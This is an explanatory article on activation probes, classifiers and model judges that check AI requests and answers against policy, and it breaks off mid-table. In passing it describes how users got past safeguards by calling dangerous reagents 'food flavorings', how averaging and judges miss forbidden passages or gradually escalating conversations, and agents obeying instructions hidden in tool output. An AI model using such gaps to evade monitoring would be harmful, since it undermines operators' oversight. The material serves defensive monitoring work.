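# Checking AI Requests and Responses Against Policy with Probes

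## What is a validation probe, and what does it check?

Operators use a validation probe to check whether a request to a language model, or the model's response, breaks a policy. A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as Gemini and Claude, and a policy is a written set of rules on what people may ask the system and what it may answer. A busy service handles far more requests and responses than its staff could read, so software has to do most of the checking.

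In most current work, the probe is a small function that developers train on labelled examples. It converts numbers that the model computes while processing a text into a score for one property, such as whether the exchange contains tax advice. Probes now run in public versions of Gemini, where they screen for people seeking help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Google DeepMind that informed these probes.

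### Two meanings of one word

The phrase "structured validation probe" has no settled definition. The closest phrase appears in the Cloud Security Alliance's *From Declaration to Detection* (2026), which describes a public library of prompts for examining AI systems. Each entry is a "structured unit" that holds the text of a prompt, the attribute it targets, and a note on how a revealing answer differs from an evasive one. A probe in this sense is a prepared test prompt sent to a system to see how it behaves. LatticeFlow's *content policy compliance*, the documentation of a commercial testing tool, uses the word the same way. The tool generates "probes" from an operator's written policy, aims them at particular rules, and sends each one through the whole application, including its filters.

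The other meaning of "probe" comes from research on neural networks. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted simple classifiers to the inner layers of image-recognition networks to find out what information each layer held. They called these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the network, which take readings without changing it.

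A test prompt creates an exchange to see how the system responds. An activation probe, which descends from Alain and Bengio's instrument, scores an exchange that a user has already begun. Test prompts check whether a complete system keeps to its policy under pressure. Questions about activation probes include how they compute a score from a model's internal state, how often they catch forbidden requests, why long answers give them trouble, how they compare and combine with other checks, and when a score justifies an action. Both methods require someone to turn the written policy into concrete examples first. From here on, "probe" alone means an activation probe.

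### Breaking a policy and doing harm

A policy check has to cover more than harm, because an organisation may also forbid things like tax advice. *COMPASS* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates universal safety concerns, such as violence and hate speech, from the rules that a single organisation makes for itself. It studies such rules using eight simulated organisations. One is a recruiting assistant whose policy forbids professional advice beyond recruiting and lists tax implications, visa guidance and contract negotiation tactics as examples.

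Suppose a candidate asks the assistant how much tax she would save by taking a signing bonus in January instead of December, and it gives her a correct and useful answer. The answer harms nobody, but it breaks the rule. An accountancy firm's policy could permit the same answer, so you can't tell from the text alone whether it is a violation, and a probe trained to detect dangerous content would not be expected to flag it.

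Organisations have practical reasons for such rules. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) cites the case of Air Canada, which was held legally responsible for refunds its chatbot had offered by mistake. The harm categories of standard safety classifiers don't cover a polite offer of a refund. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* gives the example of a bank that wants its assistant to avoid investment advice and cryptocurrencies. A general harm category can also block too much. *DynaGuard* gives the example of a medical service that may want to block sexual content but still let people discuss anatomy.

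Hoover and colleagues define a policy as a set of one or more rules, and count a conversation as a violation if it breaks any of them. Some of their rules don't concern subject matter, such as "Use no more than three sentences in a response." The policies in their hand-made test set have between one and 91 rules, with a median of ten. Since a probe scores one property, a policy with many rules may need several probes, or one probe for a broad property that stands in for many rules.

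### Where a check can sit

The candidate's question about her bonus passes three places where a check could catch it.

The earliest check comes before the model answers, when only the request exists. *Guardrails*, software documentation from the German AI company Aleph Alpha, describes an input check that every request goes through before it reaches the model. An input check would easily catch the bonus question, because it mentions tax. It would have much less evidence if the candidate only asked what to think about before accepting an offer, and the assistant brought up tax itself.

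A word list or a separate classifier can stop a request before the model processes any of it. A probe uses numbers that the model produces while processing the request, so the earliest it can check the request is just before the model starts answering. Kramár and colleagues study only checks made at that point and leave checking responses to future work.

A check can also run while the model writes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Anthropic called an exchange classifier. It first assesses the prompt by itself, then the response, a batch of tokens at a time, always together with the prompt. The context matters because a harmful answer can look innocent alone. For example, some users had got a model to refer to dangerous reagents as "food flavorings". Testers trying to defeat an older arrangement, with one classifier for requests and another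 for responses in isolation, found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries. Against the exchange classifier they found 2 in 226,000. That is roughly half the rate, but a rate based on two cases is uncertain, and the two arrangements guarded different models.

When software checks an answer while the model is still writing it, the user may see forbidden text before the check fails. Aleph Alpha's software checks each section of a streamed answer once it is finished. If a check fails, the software closes the stream and the model stops, but the text already shown stays on the user's screen. Operators have to accept this risk explicitly in their settings; otherwise the software rejects any request for a streamed answer.

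The third place to check is after the model has finished. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the developers' documentation for the British government's chatbot, describes a second call to a language model that compares the finished answer with a numbered list of rules and lists the numbers of any it broke. The rules include ones on personal information, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. A check at this stage has the most information, but the user has to wait if the system withholds the answer until the check is done. Aleph Alpha's software checks the full text even after it has checked a streamed answer section by section, because a forbidden string of digits might be split between two sections. A section that looks bad by itself may also pass as part of the whole answer, and the software acts on the most severe verdict from all the checks.

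A check on the request and a check on the response can correctly give different results for the same exchange. If the candidate asks for tax advice and the assistant declines, the response follows the policy even though the request was forbidden. Choi and colleagues count this as a success for the assistant. Anyone who trains or tests a probe has to decide whether the labels describe the request or the response.

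### From tokens to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. Kramár and colleagues take activations from one layer near the middle of the model. If each list holds *d* numbers and the request has *n* tokens, their probe receives a *d* × *n* grid of numbers and returns a single score. The model must compute these activations anyway to answer, so the probe adds only its own small calculation, which in the simplest case is a weighted sum.

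Cunningham and colleagues use training labels that mark whole exchanges as harmful or harmless, but a check that runs while the model is writing has to score every token, including the many innocent ones at the start of an exchange that later becomes harmful.

A score above a threshold triggers an alarm. The ten exchanges below show how to measure the result, using a threshold of 0.50 and invented scores from an imaginary probe for tax advice.

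| Exchange with the recruiting assistant | Breaks the tax rule? | Score | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks when to take a bonus; gets a recommendation based on tax | Yes | 0.94 | Yes |
| Asks if contract work would lower their tax; gets advice | Yes | 0.81 | Yes |
| Asks if the advertised salary is before tax; learns that it is | No | 0.66 | Yes |
| Asks about a job abroad; the answer covers how to avoid double taxation | Yes | 0.58 | Yes |
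| Asks for openings as a tax accountant; gets a list | No | 0.47 | No |
| Asks how to keep more of a first pay packet; gets tips on deductions | Yes | 0.35 | No |
| Asks which documents to upload; gets a list | No | 0.30 | No |
| Asks about the interview stages; gets an outline | No | 0.18 | No |
| Asks for help with a CV; gets suggestions | No | 0.09 | No |
| Asks where the office is; gets the address | No | 0.04 | No |

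Recall is the share of forbidden cases that raise an alarm. Four exchanges break the rule and three of them score above 0.50, so recall is 75%. Some papers instead report the share of forbidden cases missed, here 25%, as the false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of permitted cases that raise an alarm. Here it is one in six, or about 17%, because the harmless question about salary raises an alarm.

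Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At 0.70 the false alarm disappears, but recall drops to 50%. At 0.33 the probe catches all four violations but wrongly flags two of the six permitted exchanges.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", summarises the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly picked forbidden exchange scores higher than a randomly picked permitted one, with ties counting as half. Four forbidden and six permitted exchanges make 24 pairs. The two highest-scoring forbidden exchanges score higher than all six permitted ones, the one at 0.58 scores higher than five, and the one at 0.35 scores higher than four. That is 21 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. A perfect ranking would give 1, and random scores would give about 0.5. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, it can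 be high even when a probe performs badly at the threshold its operator uses.

The table also makes violations look far more common than most operators would find them. On a service with a million permitted exchanges a day, a false positive rate of one in six would produce about 167,000 false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues, by contrast, set their classifiers' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use.

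### The choices behind every probe

Two teams can start from the same policy and end up with very different checks, because each has to make five decisions.

1. The property. As *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out, someone has to define what a probe looks for before training it. A probe for tax advice offers no assurance about visa advice, even though the recruiting assistant's policy bans both in the same sentence.
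2. The place of reading. The probe can cover the request, the response or both, and it can use one layer, as in the Gemini study, or join the activations of several layers into one long list, an option that Cunningham and colleagues describe.
3. The way of combining scores across tokens. With a plain average, one forbidden sentence can vanish in a long document. If the highest single score decides, one odd token can set off an alarm. Cunningham and colleagues guard against such stray tokens in training by averaging over a short sliding window.
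4. The threshold. Kramár and colleagues choose theirs on a separate set of examples, by minimising a weighted mix of missed attacks and false alarms in which false alarms count most heavily.
5. The action that follows an alarm. The system can block the exchange, pass it to a slower and more accurate check, or merely log it for later study. Aleph Alpha's software has a milder option as well: it can forward a request with a notice that names the suspect category, so that the model can decline or answer only the harmless part.

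The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. Alarms that end a conversation must almost always be correct, but many false alarms are acceptable if they only trigger a second check. In a two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues built from text classifiers, the first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second, a rate that would be intolerable if each alarm led to a refusal.

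## How does an activation probe turn a model's internal state into a score?

The simplest activation probe scores each token in a request by taking a weighted sum of the model's activations at that token. A rule then combines these token scores into one score for the whole request. Many of the differences between published probes are in this rule.

### The score for one token

Suppose that each activation at some layer holds *d* numbers, and write *x*ⱼ for the activation of the *j*th token in a text. A linear probe gives that token the score

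*s*ⱼ = *w* · *x*ⱼ + *b*

Here *w* is a list of *d* weights, one for each number in the activation. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. *b* is a single number that shifts every score up or down. If activations held three numbers instead of thousands, the weights (2, −1, 0.5), the activation (1, 3, 4) and a *b* of −2 would give a score of 2 − 3 + 2 − 2 = −1.

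These raw scores, called logits, can be any positive or negative number. The sigmoid function, σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ), converts them to a scale from 0 to 1, as in the table of ten exchanges above. It turns −2 into 0.12, 0 into 0.5 and +4 into 0.98, so a threshold of 0.5 on that scale is a threshold of 0 on the raw scores. The converted scores look like probabilities but may not be accurate ones. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those about medical or investment advice. They found the scores imperfectly calibrated.

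A token's score also depends on the text before it, because the token's activation carries information about that text. In the candidate's question about her signing bonus, "January" comes after a mention of tax and can score differently from "January" in a question about start dates. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that combining many tokens still helps because each activation holds only a compressed and filtered version of the earlier text, and the whole sequence can supply information that no single position retains.

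### Training the weights

Training starts with texts that people or another model have labelled as forbidden or permitted. Kramár and colleagues used 3,175 texts, of which 1,928 were short requests for help with cyberattacks. An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about making bioweapons.

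A probe trained on such texts can learn to detect particular words instead of the intended property if those words reveal the label. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for examples of high and low stakes, the results relied too much on specific words. They then had the model invent situations first and write requests for each one in various tones, lengths, languages and styles. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by terms such as "minor" or "trivial", along with any that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous. Removing the ambiguous examples makes the labels more reliable but leaves few borderline cases in the probe's training data.

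Next, developers run every text through the language model, keeping its weights fixed, and take the activations at the chosen layer. Kramár and colleagues save the activations to disk so they can try many probe designs without running Gemini again. Cunningham and colleagues, whose probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses every layer, recommend recomputing the activations during training because moving so much data in and out of storage takes longer.

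If each activation holds 4,096 two-byte numbers, one layer's activations take up about 8 kilobytes per token. A text of 900,000 tokens, roughly the length of the long inputs in the Gemini tests, would then take up more than 7 gigabytes. Training on such inputs cost Kramár and colleagues 22 times as much as training on short ones, so they looked for probe designs that would learn from short texts and still work on long ones.

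The labels describe whole texts, so training needs one score per text. The simplest is the average of the token scores, and for a text of *n* tokens the probe's output is

*p* = σ((*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ)/*n*)

Cross-entropy measures how far this output is from the label *y*, which is 1 for a forbidden text and 0 for a permitted one:

loss = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for any given text. A forbidden text with an output of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the total loss, but one with an output of 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most. An optimisation program repeatedly adjusts *w* and *b* to lower the total. Kramár and colleagues run 1,000 of these adjustments, each using the entire training set.

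The result of training can depend on the random values it starts from, especially for more complicated probes. Kramár and colleagues train each design from 100 starting points and keep the version with the lowest error on a separate validation set. However, they found that the choice of design mattered much more than the starting point.

A low error doesn't prove that the probe relies on something the language model has learned. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) describes a control in which researchers trained the same kind of probe on a small model after replacing its learned weights with random ones. These probes did much worse but still better than chance, so some of what a probe detects may come from surface features of the text.

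Developers set the threshold last. They use validation data because the probe has already adapted to its training texts and would look better on them than it is. Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted mix of errors, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks 2. They first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but raised it because it led to extremely high miss rates. The threshold therefore depends on a judgement about which mistakes are worse, and developers could change it without retraining the probe.

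### One score for the whole text

For a linear probe, averaging the token scores gives the same result as averaging the activations and then scoring the average, so developers can train on a single list of numbers per text. Averaging also keeps one unusual token from changing the score much.

Averaging token scores can hide a forbidden sentence. For example, a 1,000-token request might contain a 10-token sentence asking for tax advice in the middle of a long pasted CV. If those 10 tokens score +4 each and the other 990 score −2 each, the average is (990 × −2 + 10 × 4)/1,000 = −1.94. With a threshold of 0, the probe misses the sentence, even though it scored every token in it correctly.

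*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) lists using only the last token's score among the standard options. This can work because the last activation can draw on everything before it. But if the CV continues for another page after the forbidden sentence, the last token may score −2 like the rest. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried ending the prompt with a question about whether the text contained harmful biological information, then scoring the question's final token. Adding the question makes the model more likely to gather the relevant information at that token.

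The same researchers proposed a method that keeps the scores in order, called an exponential moving average:

*E*ⱼ = α*s*ⱼ + (1 − α)*E*ⱼ₋₁, starting from *E*₀ = 0

The score for the text is the highest value that *E*ⱼ reaches. α is set to 0.5, so the current token counts for half of the average, and each earlier token counts half as much as the one after it. Distant text therefore has too little weight to hide the forbidden passage. In the example, the average rises from −2 to +1 after the first token of the forbidden run and to 3.99 after all ten.

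A single stray token can still distort an average with such a short memory. If every token in a harmless text scores −2 except for one that scores +8, perhaps because of an unusual name or a fragment of code, the moving average jumps to +3 and raises a false alarm. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues limit this effect by applying the sigmoid to each token's score before averaging. The stray token then raises the average only to about 0.56, which is below a threshold of 0.6. Kramár and colleagues average the raw scores when they test the method, so their average has no such limit.

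Another way to stop harmless text from hiding a passage is to use the highest token score and ignore the rest. Kramár and colleagues developed a version of this hard maximum called MultiMax:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (*v*ₕ · *y*ⱼ)

In this formula *y*ⱼ is the activation of token *j* after a small neural network has transformed it. The probe has several sets of weights, *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, called heads. Each head scores every token and keeps only its highest score, so a long surrounding text can't dilute it. The probe then adds up the heads' scores. One head could respond to the mention of an attack tool and another to the mention of a target, even if the two mentions are thousands of tokens apart.

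But taking the highest token score is more likely to cause a false alarm on a longer text. If one harmless token in 100,000 wrongly received a high score, and these tokens were scattered at random, a request of 1,000 tokens would have about a 1% chance of containing one. A request of 900,000 tokens would almost certainly contain at least one.

McKenzie and colleagues introduced a compromise between the average and the maximum. Their probe averages the scores in every window of *m* neighbouring tokens and takes the highest of these averages:

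score = maxₜ (*s*ₜ₋ₘ₊₁ + … + *s*ₜ)/*m*

Here *t* is the last token in the window. With a window of ten tokens, the forbidden passage in the CV scores +4. The harmless text with one stray token scores (8 − 9 × 2)/10 = −1, because the stray token's nine neighbours score −2 each. The table compares the methods on both texts, assuming that the passage and the stray token come well after the beginning and before the end.

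| How the probe combines token scores | Ten forbidden tokens at +4 | One stray token at +8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | −1.94 | −1.99 |
| Last token | −2 | −2 |
| Exponential moving average of raw scores, α = 0.5 | +3.99 | +3 |
| Hard maximum | +4 | +8 |
| Highest 10-token average | +4 | −1 |
| Highest 40-token average | −0.5 | −1.75 |

With a threshold of 0, only the ten-token window catches the passage without raising a false alarm. The example favors this window because it is exactly as long as the passage. McKenzie and colleagues used a window of 40 tokens, which would have missed this passage. A shorter window catches shorter passages but gives each stray token more influence. Cunningham and colleagues tried various widths for the sliding average they use in training and got the best results at around 16.

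### Learning which tokens matter

All the methods so far fix in advance how much each token counts. An attention probe learns this from the training data. For one head, the score is

score = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ(*v* · *y*ⱼ), where *a*ⱼ = exp(*q* · *y*ⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(*q* · *y*ᵢ)

The weights *v* produce a score for each token, as before. A second list of weights, *q*, produces a relevance for each token, and the exponential function turns these relevances into positive shares *a*ⱼ that add up to 1. Weighting the scores by these shares addresses a weakness of the plain average, in which words such as "please" and "the" count as much as the words that reveal what someone wants. A probe with several heads adds up their scores.

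Suppose the forbidden tokens in the CV have a relevance of 5 and all the others 0. Since exp(5) is about 148, the ten forbidden tokens get 60% of the total weight, and the text's score rises from −1.94 to +1.6. But the other tokens still have some weight, and in a long enough text they outweigh the forbidden ones. If the same passage appeared among 100,000 tokens, it would get only about 1.5% of the weight, and the score would fall to −1.91.

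In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the ordinary attention probe missed most of the attacks in long inputs and raised no false alarms on harmless ones. They describe the probe's problem on long inputs as raising too many alarms, but dilution explains these results better.

For use in later experiments they selected a probe that combines attention with rolling windows. It calculates an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest:

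score = maxₜ (Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ / Σⱼ *a*ⱼ)

Here *v*ⱼ is the score of token *j*, and both sums run over the ten tokens ending at *t*. Text outside the window no longer affects the average. This method protects less against stray tokens than a plain window does, because if a stray token has nearly all the relevance in its window, the average will be close to that token's own score.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* describes another design, covariance pooling, which measures how the numbers in the activations rise and fall together across a text. Kramár and colleagues also ran an automated search with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. An early version was MultiMax with adjustable weights for the heads. After about 2,500 attempts, the search produced a more elaborate design related to MultiMax that uses both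 the lowest and highest values across the text.

The best method depends on what the probe has to detect. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from attention, the plain average, and an average in which higher-scoring tokens count more. They suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, so a method that picks out one token loses necessary context. But detecting a single sentence asking for malware in a million tokens of code requires a method that can pick out a few tokens. In the SimpleStories experiments, plain averaging did poorly, a probe with exponential weights often put too much weight on a single token, and a simpler weighted average worked best.

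A probe can also lose accuracy if it combines token scores one way in training and another way in use. Exponential moving average probes train on plain averages, and some MultiMax probes train with attention weights. This can make training easier, because a hard maximum passes information back from only one token per head at each step. But when *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted weights to the last token of each text and then scored new texts by their highest-scoring token, accuracy fell in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC. The paper did not train any weights on all the tokens, so the result is evidence against the mismatch rather than against using the maximum.

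### Which layer to use

McKenzie and colleagues also used a single layer. They chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. They made that choice with an early probe design, so another layer might have suited some of their later designs better. In some models, the exact layer may not matter much. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in early experiments that linear probes worked consistently well up to the final layer.

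If a probe joins the activations of several layers, the formula stays the same but the list of weights grows. With 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, the probe would need 188,416 weights instead of 4,096. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe let through the fewest attacks when it used every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, and got worse as they removed layers. Kramár and colleagues did not compare their own probes with probes of this kind, which they list as a limitation. Training a probe on every layer also takes more storage or computation, because developers have to store or recompute all the activations.

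### Linear and non-linear probes

A linear probe can only add up evidence, so it cannot enforce some rules about combinations. Suppose the recruiting assistant may discuss salaries with candidates and interview notes with recruiters, but not salaries with recruiters or interview notes with candidates. A linear probe given only two numbers, one for the topic and one for the kind of user, could not enforce this rule. The scores of the two forbidden combinations would always add up to the same total as the scores of the two permitted ones, so no threshold could separate the forbidden combinations from the permitted ones.

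A non-linear probe can. Kramár and colleagues pass each activation through a small neural network, called a multilayer perceptron, before combining the tokens. In its simplest form this is

*y*ⱼ = *A*₁ · ReLU(*A*₂ · *x*ⱼ)

*A*₁ and *A*₂ are tables of trained weights, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. This lets the network respond to a combination of features differently from the sum of its responses to each feature alone. Their networks have two layers of 100 units each.

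However, the language model is non-linear and may already have computed the combination that matters. If one of its activations reflects whether the user is entitled to the information, a weighted sum is enough. A linear probe therefore tests whether the model represents the relevant property in a form that a weighted sum can detect. If it doesn't, a non-linear probe can still compute the property from the activations.

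Comparisons between linear and non-linear probes are easy to get wrong. On a set of public classification tasks, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while a logistic regression from earlier research, also linear, reached 0.94. They attribute the gap to their training settings, which they had tuned for probes with many more weights. If they had compared their non-linear probes only with their own linear one, much of the non-linear probes' apparent benefit would have come from those settings.

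### Why the extra cost is small

A probe reuses activations that the model already computes, so the only extra computation is the probe's own formula. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model, assuming 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, so the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

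A linear probe on a single layer would need 8,192 operations per token, about a millionth of what the small classifier needs. McKenzie and colleagues report a similarly large reduction compared with the language models they tested as monitors. Even a non-linear probe with two layers of 100 units would need only about 840,000 operations per token.

Attention probes look more expensive, because each new token changes the shares of all the earlier ones. Kramár and colleagues avoid recalculating them by keeping two numbers for each head: the current weighted average *A* and the sum *Z* of the exponentials so far. If a new token has the score *v* and the relevance *r*, the update is

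new *Z* = *Z* + exp(*r*), new *A* = *A* + (exp(*r*) / new *Z*) × (*v* − *A*)

After 990 tokens with a score of −2 and a relevance of 0, *A* is −2 and *Z* is 990. The first forbidden token, with a score of +4 and a relevance of 5, gets a share of 148/1,138, or 13%, and raises the average to −1.22. The software can then discard that token's activation. Computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, while memory use stays constant. An exponential moving average is even simpler because it stores only one number, so Cunningham and colleagues use it in operation instead of the sliding window from training.

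The saving in computation depends on the language model processing nothing extra for the probe. When Cunningham, Peng and colleagues add a question to the end of a prompt, the model has to process the question's tokens too. This delays the answer and, in their illustrative estimates, which leave out confidential details of the model, raises the added computation from 0.1% of the model's own to 3%. If an operator had to run a large model solely to obtain activations, using the probe would take as much computation as running the model.

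## How do probes differ from filters, text classifiers and model judges?

Like a text classifier, an activation probe is a classifier in the statistical sense, because it learns from labelled examples to sort cases into two groups. But a text classifier starts from the words and has to extract their meaning with its own layers, whereas a probe starts from activations that the model serving the user has already computed.

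Filters and model judges don't need training examples for each new policy. A filter applies a hand-written rule, such as a list of banned words or a pattern that matches card numbers. A model judge is a general language model whose prompt contains the policy and the text to check.

| | Filter | Text classifier | Activation probe | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Text | Text | Activations of the model that serves the user | Text and written instructions |
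| Cost per exchange | Almost nothing | A run of a separate, usually small, model | A small calculation on existing activations | A run of a general model on the instructions and the text |
| Needs access to the served model's internals? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Work if the policy changes | Edit the rule | Label new examples and retrain | Label new examples and retrain | Edit the instructions and test again |
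| Work if the served model changes | None | Usually none | Test again, and repair or retrain if accuracy has fallen | None, unless the same model is also the judge |
| Explanation | The word or pattern that matched | A category and a score | A score, and in some designs the tokens that raised it | A verdict, and reasons if the instructions ask for them |

### Cost and upkeep

Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, the documentation for a commercial product in its test phase, describes a typical model judge. The judge has to process the policy again for every message, and the customer pays for every token in the policy prompt, the message and the judge's reply. The user may have to wait up to 30 seconds for each check, including one retry, and the software blocks the message if the judge fails to answer. But the customer can change the policy by editing a prompt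 of up to 5,000 characters.

A probe adds much less delay. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found that capturing one layer's activations in a model with 7 billion parameters added no measurable delay to a single request and 0.067% when the model processed eight at once. These figures leave out the probe's own calculation, which is also small. But the operator needs access to the activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

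A probe also needs more upkeep, because its weights fit the activations of one version of one model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small models, changed the models in up to twelve ways, and applied the old probes to the changed models' activations. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new examples, did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method.

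The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all the changes, probes for personal information had a drop of this size in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. The information was usually still in the activations but in a slightly different form. In a smaller set of tests, Duan repaired all 111 probes that needed it by realigning the activations, without any new labels. A bank that fine-tunes its assistant every month would still have to retest its probes each time to find out which need repair.

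### One question to a bank's assistant

Suppose a bank's policy lets its assistant explain how to recognise and avoid card fraud but forbids instructions for committing it. A customer asks, "How do thieves copy a card at a cash machine?" The policy permits the question, as long as the answer stays general.

A filter that bans the phrase "copy a card" would block the customer. Removing the phrase from the list would also let through someone who wanted to build a copying device, and a thief could avoid the ban anyway by writing "duplicate". Filters work better when the forbidden thing has a fixed form, such as a 16-digit card number. For this reason, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) left policies like a ban on opening particular files by name out of the benchmark in *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems*. One policy in the benchmark forbids users to request session cookies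 or temporary session files. A filter for the word "temporary" would wrongly block a permitted request in the benchmark, which asks the system to store the user's working files temporarily.

A text classifier can recognise many wordings of the same request, but it may learn the wrong distinction. If nearly all its training examples about card fraud came from criminals, it could learn to flag the topic and would then block the customer's request too.

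A probe trained on the same examples could make the same mistake. The activations may well differ between a worried customer and a thief, but the probe may not learn to use that difference unless the training data includes both. The probe also gives only a score, so the bank's staff can't tell from a 0.7 whether the word "thieves", the mention of a cash machine or something else caused the alarm.

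A model judge with the bank's policy in its prompt would probably let the question through, since the policy explicitly allows explanations. Suppose the customer then writes, "And how would I keep the owner from noticing?" The judge in Databricks' product receives only the text of the latest message, not the earlier conversation or the assistant's instructions. On its own, this message could be about a surprise party. According to the documentation, the judge can't detect a conversation that escalates gradually. A probe would have an advantage because the activations for the new message also depend on the earlier question about copying cards.

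The judge's explanation may be no better than the probe's. Databricks' blocking checks return only a yes or no and a confidence between 0 and 1, and a "yes" blocks the message at any confidence. A bank could use a different judge and ask it for reasons. Written reasons would be easier to read than a score, but a language model's stated reasons don't always match what produced its verdict.

### Do activations contain anything that the text does not?

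People sometimes recommend probes on the grounds that they detect what the text hides. Gao gives a short argument against the literal version of this claim. Let *O* be all the text the model has processed, *A* the resulting activations and *Y* the property to detect, such as whether the exchange breaks the policy. The model's weights are fixed, so the activations are a function of the text, *A* = *f*(*O*), and

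*I*(*Y*; *A* | *O*) = 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much *A* reduces the uncertainty about *Y* once *O* is known. It is zero because the model produces only one set of activations for each text. Any rule *h* that decides from the activations can also decide from the text by running the model first, since *h*(*A*) = *h*(*f*(*O*)). The best possible check on the text therefore makes no more errors than the best possible check on the activations.

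The argument holds only if *O* includes everything the model processed. In the card owner example, the judge received one message while the activations depended on the whole conversation, so the probe had more information. The bank could remove this advantage by sending the judge the whole conversation and paying for the extra tokens.

The argument also puts no limit on the complexity of the text check or on the data and computing time it may use, but real checks have such limits. Telling someone who has the number 8,633 that its prime factors are 89 and 97 gives them no new information, but it saves them the work of finding the factors. Similarly, a language model does a great deal of computation to turn the customer's words into activations. A small probe can use the result, while a small text classifier might need many more examples to learn the same distinction.

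The function *f* also contains the model's weights, which a separate text classifier doesn't have. The weights should matter little for questions about the text itself, such as whether a request asks for instructions to copy a card, but may matter more for questions about the model, such as whether it is about to refuse.

Whether activations help in practice therefore depends on what the operator would use instead. Gao compared them with text-based checks on several tasks, setting thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 5%. On the high-stakes conversations that McKenzie and colleagues collected, a classifier using only word features had a recall of 38%, compared with 50% for a probe and 64% for the two combined. The probe's lead over the word features could be due to chance, but the gain from combining them was clear. Adding a probe might have helped a stronger text classifier less.

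On another task, predicting whether a small Llama model would refuse a request, the probe's recall was 72%. The text-based check reached 61%, even though it included forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model. But the probe did no better than the text-based check at predicting whether an AI agent would obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. Each caught 2 of the 38 cases. With thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, the probe caught 20 and the text-based check caught 22.

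Probes and text classifiers can also make different mistakes on the same text because they process it differently. *Activation Monitoring* (Patel and Wang, 2024) found that simple probes were competitive with strong text classifiers and that the two made uncorrelated errors. Uncorrelated errors are a reason to use several checks together, even if neither kind is better overall.

### How much the original computations matter

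If activations are valuable mainly because they save work, a monitor should do almost as well when the model processes the same text a second time. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* by giving monitors either the original computations or computations from an altered copy of the exchange.

In the researchers' main task, a model read a story from an online forum and decided whether its author was in the wrong, answering only A or B. The prompt also contained a hint, such as the user's opinion that the author was in the wrong. The researchers kept only the cases in which the model gave the answer the hint suggested. The monitor had to predict, from the version with the hint, whether the hint had changed the model's answer. The researchers could check this because they had also asked the same question without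 the hint.

The monitors were more powerful than the probes described so far. Each was a LoRA adapter, a small set of trained weights added to the model. The researchers activated it only after the model had answered, when they added the question "Would the answer have changed without the hint?" The adapter could use the model's stored computations from the whole exchange, so the result didn't depend on choosing the right layer or the right way to combine tokens.

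The researchers trained one monitor on the original computations and three others on computations from altered copies. In the first copy, they paraphrased the story. In the second, they kept the exact text but put the whole exchange into a single user message. In the third, they kept the text and the format but added an opening note that this was a replay of an earlier conversation. Every monitor had to predict what had happened in the original run. The table gives the AUROC for each monitor, averaged over five training runs, and for a simple comparison that needs no training.

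| Basis for the prediction | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original computations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
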